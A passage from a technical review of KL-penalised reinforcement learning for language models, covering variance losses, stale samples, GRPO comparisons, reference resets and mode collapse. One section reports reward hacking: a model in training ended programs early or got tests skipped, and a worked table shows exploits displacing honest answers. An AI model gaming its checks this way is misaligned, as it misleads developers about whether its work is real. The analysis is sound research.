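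### Why the penalty makes old samples safe

Such an update can still fail when the samples come from a fixed policy. Suppose three responses have rewards of 1, 0.8 and 0, and the sampling policy gives them probabilities of 0.1, 0.5 and 0.4. The mean reward, used as the baseline, is 0.5. If each response has its own adjustable score, the updates to the three scores are 0.05, 0.15 and −0.2. These updates never change, because neither the samples nor the baseline depends on the current policy. Training therefore ends with the second-best response at probability 1. With a 0/1 reward, the policy would still end up on right answers, but more common right answers would displace rarer ones.

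A fixed KL penalty prevents this. Cao and colleagues showed that π* can then be stationary without importance ratios, provided that the baseline at π* is β log Z. The group's mean regularised reward meets this condition under any sampling policy, because at π* every response has a regularised reward of β log Z. Old samples therefore can't move the policy away from π*.

This makes π* stationary, but away from π* the update is the gradient of the variance loss and so a biased estimate of the gradient of J. Cao and colleagues also show that minimising the variance is equivalent to minimising a squared Bellman residual summed over the response. A Bellman residual is the mismatch between the rewards and the predicted values at successive steps, and many older reinforcement learning methods learn by reducing it.

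The argument requires deterministic transitions, meaning that the text so far and the chosen token fully determine the model's next input. Ordinary text generation meets this requirement because the next state is the old text plus the chosen token. The requirement may not hold when the model interacts with a search tool or a simulated user.

Suppose a search returns a useful or a useless page with equal probability, and the model then answers. Under π_ref, the answer is right 80% of the time after a useful page and 20% after a useless one. With β = 1, the optimum is right 91.6% and 40.5% of the time. Its regularised reward is 0.865 after a useful page and 0.295 after a useless one, so luck gives every answer an advantage of 0.285 or −0.285. If the samples come from π_ref, the update moves the policy towards π_ref after useful pages and away from it after useless ones:

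| Page | Advantage of either answer | Right answers in the samples | Right answers at π* | Gradient on log-odds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Useful | 0.285 | 80% | 91.6% | −0.033 |
| Useless | −0.285 | 20% | 40.5% | 0.058 |

So π* is no longer stationary. This is the same effect as the drift that Marek and Ryabinin found with mismatched engines, and it disappears with fresh samples. Random noise in the final score is less harmful because it comes after all the model's choices, so it averages out and only adds variance.

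### Comparisons with GRPO

In the most direct comparison on language models, Ritter and colleagues trained Qwen3-4B-Thinking on mathematics problems with OAPL and with a version of GRPO that used importance ratios to correct for engine mismatch. GRPO's samples were at most one iteration old, while OAPL sent new weights to the inference engine only every 50 iterations. Over three runs, OAPL did better than GRPO on AIME 2025 and two other sets of competition problems, whether the model had one, five or ten attempts. OAPL also remained stable when it updated the engine every 100 iterations.

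GRPO's entropy collapsed but OAPL's didn't, which Ritter and colleagues attribute to OAPL's KL term and infrequent synchronisation. The comparison changes both at once, so it doesn't isolate the effect of the squared loss. The benchmark scores also average each run's highest accuracy, which can overstate the performance of a method whose accuracy fluctuates.

For programming, Ritter's team compared OAPL with DeepCoder, a public 14-billion-parameter model trained with a modified GRPO. OAPL started from the same base model and used samples up to about 400 gradient steps old. It matched or slightly beat DeepCoder on 279 LiveCodeBench problems after about 200,000 training responses, compared with DeepCoder's 650,000. However, the team dropped prompts that the base model never solved in eight attempts, and reported the best of four checkpoints. They also couldn't reproduce DeepCoder's published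 score of 60.6%, so the comparison uses the lower score from their own test.

Ou, Si and colleagues (2026), in *Diffusion Alignment Beyond KL*, tested a variance loss with a learned mean on Stable Diffusion 1.5, an image generator. They used HPSv2, a model of human preferences, as the training reward, and also measured how well images matched their prompts (CLIPScore) and how varied the images were (DreamSim). Their method, VMPO, has two versions, which assign rewards to intermediate steps differently.

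| Model | HPSv2 | CLIPScore | DreamSim |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 0.237 | 0.272 | 0.439 |
| GRPO | 0.268 | 0.265 | 0.322 |
| VMPO-R2G | 0.272 | 0.271 | 0.367 |
| VMPO-Diff | 0.282 | 0.262 | 0.292 |

VMPO-R2G had about the same reward as GRPO and more variety, while VMPO-Diff had a higher reward but less variety. Because variety changed in opposite directions, the results don't show a general advantage for the variance loss. Ou and colleagues see signs of reward hacking in both GRPO and VMPO.

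The other experiments use different baselines. The AGRO paper compares AGRO with a KL-regularised policy gradient, using only responses from π_ref. AGRO reached a higher peak and did better after the same number of epochs. When about half the samples were old and the rest were fresh, the two methods did not differ significantly.

Bartoldson and colleagues report that TBA made training at least four times faster on arithmetic, summarisation and automated red-teaming, which searches for prompts that provoke harmful responses. On arithmetic, they compared it with published results for PPO, RLOO and other methods. Most of the speedup comes from separating generation and training. With 16 GPUs, 15 generate responses continuously while one trains on stored responses. The trainer sometimes favours high-reward responses, which would make correct importance ratios hard to compute, but the variance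 loss doesn't need these ratios.

### Limits of squared losses

The proofs require the sampling policy to cover every response that π_ref can produce. A language model gives every token some probability, so it meets this requirement in theory, but a real batch contains only a few responses. Suppose π_ref gives three responses probabilities of 0.2, 0.4 and 0.4, and the third never appears in the data. The loss then fixes the ratio between the first two probabilities in the trained policy and allows any probability for the third. Cao and colleagues bound how far the trained policy falls short of π*, but the bound depends on how well the data cover every policy the network could represent.

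They show that lowering the baseline by a constant δ relaxes this requirement, because it adds δ times the gradient for imitating the sampled responses. The data then only have to cover the comparison policy. The lower baseline also shifts the optimum slightly. With samples from π_ref, β = 1 and δ = 0.1, the two-answer policy settles at 0.378 instead of 0.405.

A small β makes the loss sensitive to errors in the reward. The loss fits log(π/π_ref) to r/β minus a constant, so at β = 0.04 an error of 0.1 in the reward becomes an error of 2.5 in the log-probability, or a factor of 12 in the probability. A large β is also impractical for long responses, because the gradient of the squared penalty grows with the number of tokens. The AGRO paper recommends reducing β in proportion to length. The loss does avoid the extreme variance of whole-response importance ratios, because it adds the tokens'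 log-ratios instead of multiplying their ratios.

A network that can't represent π* can't reach zero loss, and the result of training then depends on the sampling policy. Suppose a network has one parameter, which shifts the log-odds of option A by the same amount on two questions. A is right on the first and wrong on the second, π_ref chooses it half the time on both, and β = 1. The exact objective is highest with no shift. If the samples contain A 50% of the time on the first question but only 10% on the second, minimising the variance loss raises the log-odds by 0.47, because the first question's rewards vary more in the data. Fresh samples would remove this bias. Real networks share parameters across many more questions, so old samples probably change their results too.

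These losses have also been tested less on large models than PPO and GRPO. The language models in the experiments above have at most 14 billion parameters. Ritter and colleagues list Kimi K2, Moonshot AI's trillion-parameter model, among the systems that use a squared loss with a group baseline. This shows that the approach can work at that scale, but without a matching GRPO run it doesn't show whether it works better than GRPO. The proofs also don't guarantee stable training. The AGRO paper says that training can still become unstable when the samples are far enough from the current policy, and suggests that importance sampling might help.

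## Whether the exact objective is the right target

A practical algorithm can target π* directly by using a squared loss. This is useful only if the developer wants π*, and many developers no longer aim for it. Some set β to zero and maximise expected reward alone, while others keep the penalty but replace the reference policy from time to time. A separate criticism is that π* lacks variety, because it can put nearly all its probability on one of several good answers.

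### Training with β = 0

DAPO and Dr. GRPO both leave out the KL penalty. DAPO argues that staying near the initial model is part of the goal when training on human preferences, but that a model learning long reasoning moves far from its starting point, so the restriction is unnecessary. The Dr. GRPO paper argues that the penalty isn't needed because the checker stays accurate however far the policy moves. Leaving it out also saves memory and computation, since the reference model no longer has to be stored or process every response.

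Practitioners differ on whether to use the KL penalty. TRL changed its default β for GRPO from 0.04 to 0 in 2025, and at that setting it doesn't load a reference model. *UloRL* (2025), a recipe for very long outputs, follows DAPO in dropping the penalty. Two multimodal recipes from 2026 keep it. *Escape the Language Prior* (2026), on audio reasoning, recommends β = 0.002 after trying values from 0.001 to 0.02. *CogniRoute* (2026) applies one penalty to the model's text and another to the router that chooses its experts.

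DAPO's argument from distance holds only if the penalty keeps the policy from reaching higher reward, and the fact that the policy moves doesn't show this. With a 0/1 reward, the always-right policy closest to π_ref keeps the right responses in their original proportions, and its KL from π_ref is log(1/p), where p is the reference success rate. That is 1.6 for a success rate of 20% and 13.8 for one in a million. At β = 0.001, a KL of 13.8 subtracts only 0.014 from the objective, so the exact penalty would hardly restrain a policy that moved no further than it had to.

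A real network moves further, because learning to reason at length changes its style on every prompt. If that raised the KL to 500, the penalty at β = 0.001 would cancel half the reward for a right answer. GRPO's penalty, k3 in the loss, can also pull the policy toward the reference much more strongly than the exact penalty does on tokens that have become rare. The argument is therefore stronger against GRPO's surrogate than against the exact objective. It also has some experimental support, since raising β lowered scores in both of the stable configurations that Shah and colleagues tested.

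Keeping a frozen reference model takes a modest amount of extra memory. Training with Adam commonly takes about 16 bytes per parameter, and a 16-bit copy of the reference model adds two. LoRA needs no second copy, because switching off its added weights recovers the reference model.

Setting β to zero also changes the target in a way that a very small β does not. As β approaches zero, π* approaches the always-right policy that keeps the reference policy's proportions among correct responses. At exactly zero, every always-right policy is optimal, as *Learning to Generalize from Sparse and Underspecified Rewards* (2019) pointed out for expected reward. The training dynamics then determine which of these policies the model learns.

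### Whether models exploit checkers

The claim that a checker can't be over-optimised holds best when the checker compares a final number with a known answer. It is weaker for code, where a program can pass the tests without solving the problem. *Monitoring Reasoning Models for Misbehavior* (Baker, Huizinga et al., 2025) reports that a model OpenAI was training on coding tasks learned to end the program before all the tests ran, and to get tests skipped. The model exploited these rewards even though they came from a program rather than a learned reward model.

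A checker without known answers is even easier to exploit. *Don't Peek at the Answer* (2026) studies training that rewards an answer for agreeing with the majority of the group. The policy can earn this reward by giving the same answer every time, even if that answer is wrong.

Whether a KL penalty helps depends on how common the exploit is under π_ref. Suppose a question has an honest right answer, an exploit that also earns a reward of 1, and a wrong answer that earns 0. The exact optimum is then:

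| Honest answer under π_ref | Exploit under π_ref | β | Honest at π* | Exploit at π* | Wrong at π* |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0.001 | 1 | 0.404 | 0.002 | 0.594 |
| 0.2 | 0.001 | 0.1 | 0.995 | 0.005 | 0.0002 |
| 0.000001 | 0.001 | 1 | 0.000003 | 0.003 | 0.997 |
| 0.000001 | 0.001 | 0.1 | 0.001 | 0.956 | 0.043 |

On the easier question, honest answers stay 200 times as common as exploits at any β. The objective without a penalty doesn't give this protection. On the hard question, the policy nearly always cheats at β = 0.1. Raising β to 1 prevents this but also stops the policy from learning the honest answer. The case for using a penalty alongside a checker therefore depends on honest solutions being more common than exploits at the start, on most training prompts. Even then, cheating learned on hard prompts could spread to easy ones through the shared parameters.

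*Don't Peek at the Answer* makes a stronger claim for its own method, which removes both the reward gradient and the KL term from the tokens of the final answer. It proves that a policy that forces agreement by degrading its reasoning incurs a KL penalty proportional to the length of the reasoning. The proof assumes that the degraded text differs from π_ref at a constant fraction of positions, and it does not address the size of β. If each altered token adds 0.1 to the KL and β is 0.001, the policy could alter 10,000 tokens before the penalty outweighed a reward of 1, and an exploit that takes one line of code would incur a far smaller penalty.

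### Learned rewards and heavy tails

The penalty has a clearer purpose when the reward is a learned model. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2023), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, used a large reward model in place of human judgement, trained smaller reward models on its labels, and optimised policies against the smaller ones. As the policy moved away from its starting point, the large model's score rose and then fell, while the small model's score kept rising. Huang's summarisation runs failed in a similar way, scoring well on reward minus penalty while producing text without spaces.

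This is evidence for limiting the distance from π_ref, but it is less clearly evidence for using a penalty to do so. In the same experiments, adding a KL penalty gave no better large-model score at a given KL than stopping training early. To justify the penalty, one would have to show that it leads to a better policy at the same distance, or at least that it is easier to set than a stopping point.

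*Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) shows that, for some reward errors, no limit on the KL is enough to ensure that higher learned reward brings higher quality. It models the learned reward as true quality plus an error. If the error is heavy-tailed under π_ref, meaning that its probability of exceeding t falls more slowly than any exponential in t, then policies exist with arbitrarily high expected reward, arbitrarily small KL from π_ref, and almost no improvement in quality.

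Suppose the reward under π_ref exceeds t with probability 1/t², and high scores are unrelated to quality. A policy can match π_ref except that one response in 1,000 scores above 10,000. This raises its expected reward by about 20 at a KL of 0.011 from π_ref. Scoring above a million once in 100,000 responses gives the same increase at a KL of 0.00015. If the tail were light, such as e⁻ᵗ, scoring above 10,000 once in 1,000 responses would require a KL of about 10.

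If the reward has a heavy tail under π_ref, then Z, the average of exp(r/β) over π_ref, is infinite for every β. In that case π* does not exist and J has no maximum.

The KL penalty can work when quality and error are both light-tailed and independent. Kwa and colleagues prove that in this case, if quality also has no upper bound, the quality of the optimal policy grows without limit as β approaches zero. They concede that independence probably fails in practice.

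They also tested whether real reward models have heavy tails. Scores from Starling, a 7-billion-parameter reward model, on 16,000 responses from Llama 7B-chat looked roughly normal, which is light-tailed. The result for random tokens was ambiguous. A search for adversarial text found a high-scoring sequence with a log-probability of about −1,340 under Llama. Producing it 1% of the time would result in a KL divergence of 13.35 and raise the average reward by less than 0.03.

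The result is therefore a warning about rewards that might arise, but the models tested showed little sign of the problem. The problem can't occur with a bounded reward, so 0/1 checkers don't have it, and capping a learned reward removes it. A cap doesn't stop ordinary exploitation, as the table of honest answers and exploits shows.

### Forgetting and staying close without a penalty

Shah and colleagues list catastrophic forgetting, in which a model loses skills that the new training doesn't exercise, among the problems the penalty is meant to reduce. Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025), in *RL's Razor*, give a reason to expect less forgetting even without a penalty. They found that models trained by reinforcement learning kept more of their earlier abilities than models trained by supervised fine-tuning, at similar performance on the new task. Forgetting rose with the KL between the trained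 and original models, measured on the new task. They argue that on-policy training is biased towards the policies closest to the original among those that solve the task.

The two-answer question shows why this is plausible if the right answer, a, is split into a common form with a reference probability of 0.16 and a rare form with 0.04. If each response has its own adjustable score and training follows the average gradient of expected reward, the common form has a probability of 0.973 and the rare form 0.017 when the success rate reaches 99%. The KL from π_ref is then 1.70. The lowest possible KL at that success rate is 1.54, while a supervised model trained to give the rare form 99% of the time would have a KL of 3.13. On-policy training ends close to the minimum because it can only reinforce responses that the model already gives.

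This argument justifies dropping the penalty only if the samples are fresh and the KL on training prompts predicts damage elsewhere. Samples are less fresh in asynchronous training, which Shah and colleagues found unstable without a penalty. The penalty also depends on the second condition, because it too measures distance only on the training prompts. Moreover, a model trained with reinforcement learning can forget less than one trained with supervised fine-tuning and still forget a lot. *The Choice of Divergence* (Li, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) describes forgetting as something that often accompanies reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards.

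### Resetting the reference policy

Periodically resetting the reference policy keeps the KL penalty without tying the policy to its starting point. Liu, Diao and colleagues (2025), in *ProRL*, trained a 1.5-billion-parameter reasoning model for more than 2,000 steps with a KL penalty. They found that the penalty could dominate the loss, so they periodically replaced π_ref with a recent copy of the policy and restarted the optimiser. They argue that dropping the penalty makes more sense for a base model than for one that already reasons well and could lose that ability.

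As with GVPO++, n stages that each reach their optimum give the same result as a single run with a penalty of β/n against the original model. If the original model answers a question correctly once in a million attempts, then at β = 0.1 the success rate rises to 2% after one such stage and 99.8% after two. With more resets, the target approaches a policy that always answers correctly and keeps the original relative probabilities of the correct answers, which is also the limit as β approaches zero. Real stages end before the optimum, so no fixed β describes the whole run, and the penalty mainly limits how far the policy moves between resets.

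Resets thus remove protection against slow drift. If the policy has begun to exploit its reward by the time of a reset, the new penalty keeps it close to a model that already does so. Resets make sense only if each copy is a model worth staying close to, which a developer can check only with something other than the training reward. It is also hard to tell how much of the gains came from resets, since Zhang and colleagues combined them with several other changes in RPG.

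### Several good answers

GX-Chen, Prakash and colleagues (2025), in *KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning is Designed to Mode Collapse*, object to the optimum itself. Mode collapse means that a policy gives only one or a few of the good answers available. They start from the ratio of two responses' probabilities at π*, in which Z cancels:

log( π*(y₁)/π*(y₂) ) = log( π_ref(y₁)/π_ref(y₂) ) + ( r(y₁) − r(y₂) )/β

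If two responses are equally likely under π_ref and their rewards differ by 0.1, then at β = 0.001 the better one is e¹⁰⁰, or about 10⁴³, times as likely at the optimum. *Adversarial Training for Process Reward Models* (2025) claims that a KL penalty prevents mode collapse because the optimum gives every response a nonzero probability. The probabilities are nonzero, but a response with a probability of 10⁻⁴³ will never be sampled in practice.

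With equal rewards the last term vanishes, so the common and rare forms of answer a stay at their reference odds of 4 to 1 for any β, as the first two rows below show:

| Policy | Common right form | Rare right form | Wrong answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exact optimum, β = 1 | 0.324 | 0.081 | 0.595 |
| Exact optimum, β = 0.1 | 0.800 | 0.200 | 0.0002 |
| No penalty, at 99% success | 0.973 | 0.017 | 0.010 |
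| MARA, β = 1 | 0.260 | 0.260 | 0.479 |
| MARA, β = 0.1 | 0.500 | 0.500 | 0.0001 |

"Designed to mode collapse" describes the case of unequal rewards better than the case of equal rewards. When right answers have equal rewards, π* is exactly as varied among them as π_ref is, so it preserves any imbalance in π_ref without adding to it.

When both the rewards and the reference probabilities differ, β determines which response is more likely. In one simulation, a response with reward 0.75 had a log-probability of −4.05 under π_ref, and one with reward 1 had −5.95. The formula predicts that they are equally likely at β = 0.25/1.90, or 0.132. As predicted, the more likely response under the trained policy changed between β = 0.15 and β = 0.10.

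Dropping the penalty makes the equal-reward case worse, as the table's third row shows. Sinha, Elango and Liu explain why in *Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning* (2026). When each outcome has its own score, gradient ascent changes that score in proportion to the outcome's probability times its advantage. The more common of two right answers with the same advantage therefore gains faster. Their claim that the resulting collapse is inevitable and exponential, whatever the regularisation, is too strong for equal rewards. The advantages shrink as the success rate rises, so in the example the odds eventually grow only with the square root of training time. With a KL penalty, the exact gradient stops at π*, where the odds are 4 to 1.

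### Changing the reward to keep variety

The remedy that GX-Chen and colleagues propose, Mode Anchored Reward Augmentation (MARA), changes the rewards so that all good responses have the same probability at the optimum. Within a batch, it takes the responses whose reward reaches a threshold and picks as an anchor, z, the one most likely under π_ref. Every other good response y then receives the reward

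r(z) + β( log π_ref(z) − log π_ref(y) ).

At β = 1, the rare form's reward rises from 1 to 1 + log 4, or about 2.39, which exactly offsets its lower reference probability.

They tested this by asking Qwen2.5-3B to pick 1 or 2 at random, with a reward of 1 for either number in the right format. Under ordinary training, all but one run collapsed to a single number, usually 1, which the base model preferred. With MARA, many runs gave both numbers about equally often. In theory, π* keeps the base model's odds, so the ordinary runs collapsed further than predicted. Sampling noise and the kind of training dynamics that Sinha and colleagues describe probably explain the extra collapse.

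On open-ended chat with Qwen3-1.7B, MARA scored 1.45 with a reverse-KL penalty and 1.60 with a forward-KL penalty on a reward model not used in training, compared with 1.32 for GRPO and 1.28 for RLOO. The reverse-KL version gave 4.14 distinct kinds of answer per prompt and the forward-KL version 4.62, compared with 3.96 for GRPO. The standard errors were about 0.25, so only the forward-KL version has a clear lead in variety, and a measure based on the meaning of the responses showed no gain for either. In a search for drug-like molecules, MARA found 6,834 high-scoring molecules on one task, compared with 6,569 for the standard method, but most differences across tasks were within the variation between runs.

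MARA works well only if the reward captures everything that matters about a response. Above the threshold, MARA cancels the preference for text that is likely under π_ref, so a garbled solution that ends in the right number would have the same target probability as a clear one. In the earlier example with 0.2 and 0.001, the exploit would become as common as the honest answer. Preserving π_ref's odds both limits variety and protects against rare exploits, so a developer can't remove one effect and keep the other without a way to distinguish rare good responses from rare exploits.

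Sinha and colleagues instead divide each reward by the share of the group that gave the same outcome. In a group of eight with four copies of a common right answer, one rare right answer and three wrong ones, the rewards become 2, 8 and 0. The group mean is 2, so only the rare answer has a positive advantage. The method, IPS-GRPO, is designed to make each outcome's probability proportional to its reward. On a two-dimensional grid with four equally good regions, it reduced the distance to that target from 0.028 to 0.003, while GRPO settled on one region. IPS-GRPO requires a way to tell when two responses have the same outcome. On a mathematics problem with one correct number, it would not increase the variety of solution methods.

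Li and colleagues suggest changing the divergence, out of concern that training often lowers pass@k, the chance of at least one right answer in k attempts, even as single-attempt accuracy improves. However, no penalty of the form Σ π_ref · f(π/π_ref), with f smooth and strictly convex, can rebalance equally rewarded answers at the optimum. There, r − β f′(π/π_ref) is the same for every response the optimal policy still produces, so equal rewards again mean equal ratios to π_ref. A different divergence could still help during training by more strongly restoring probability to answers that are about to disappear.
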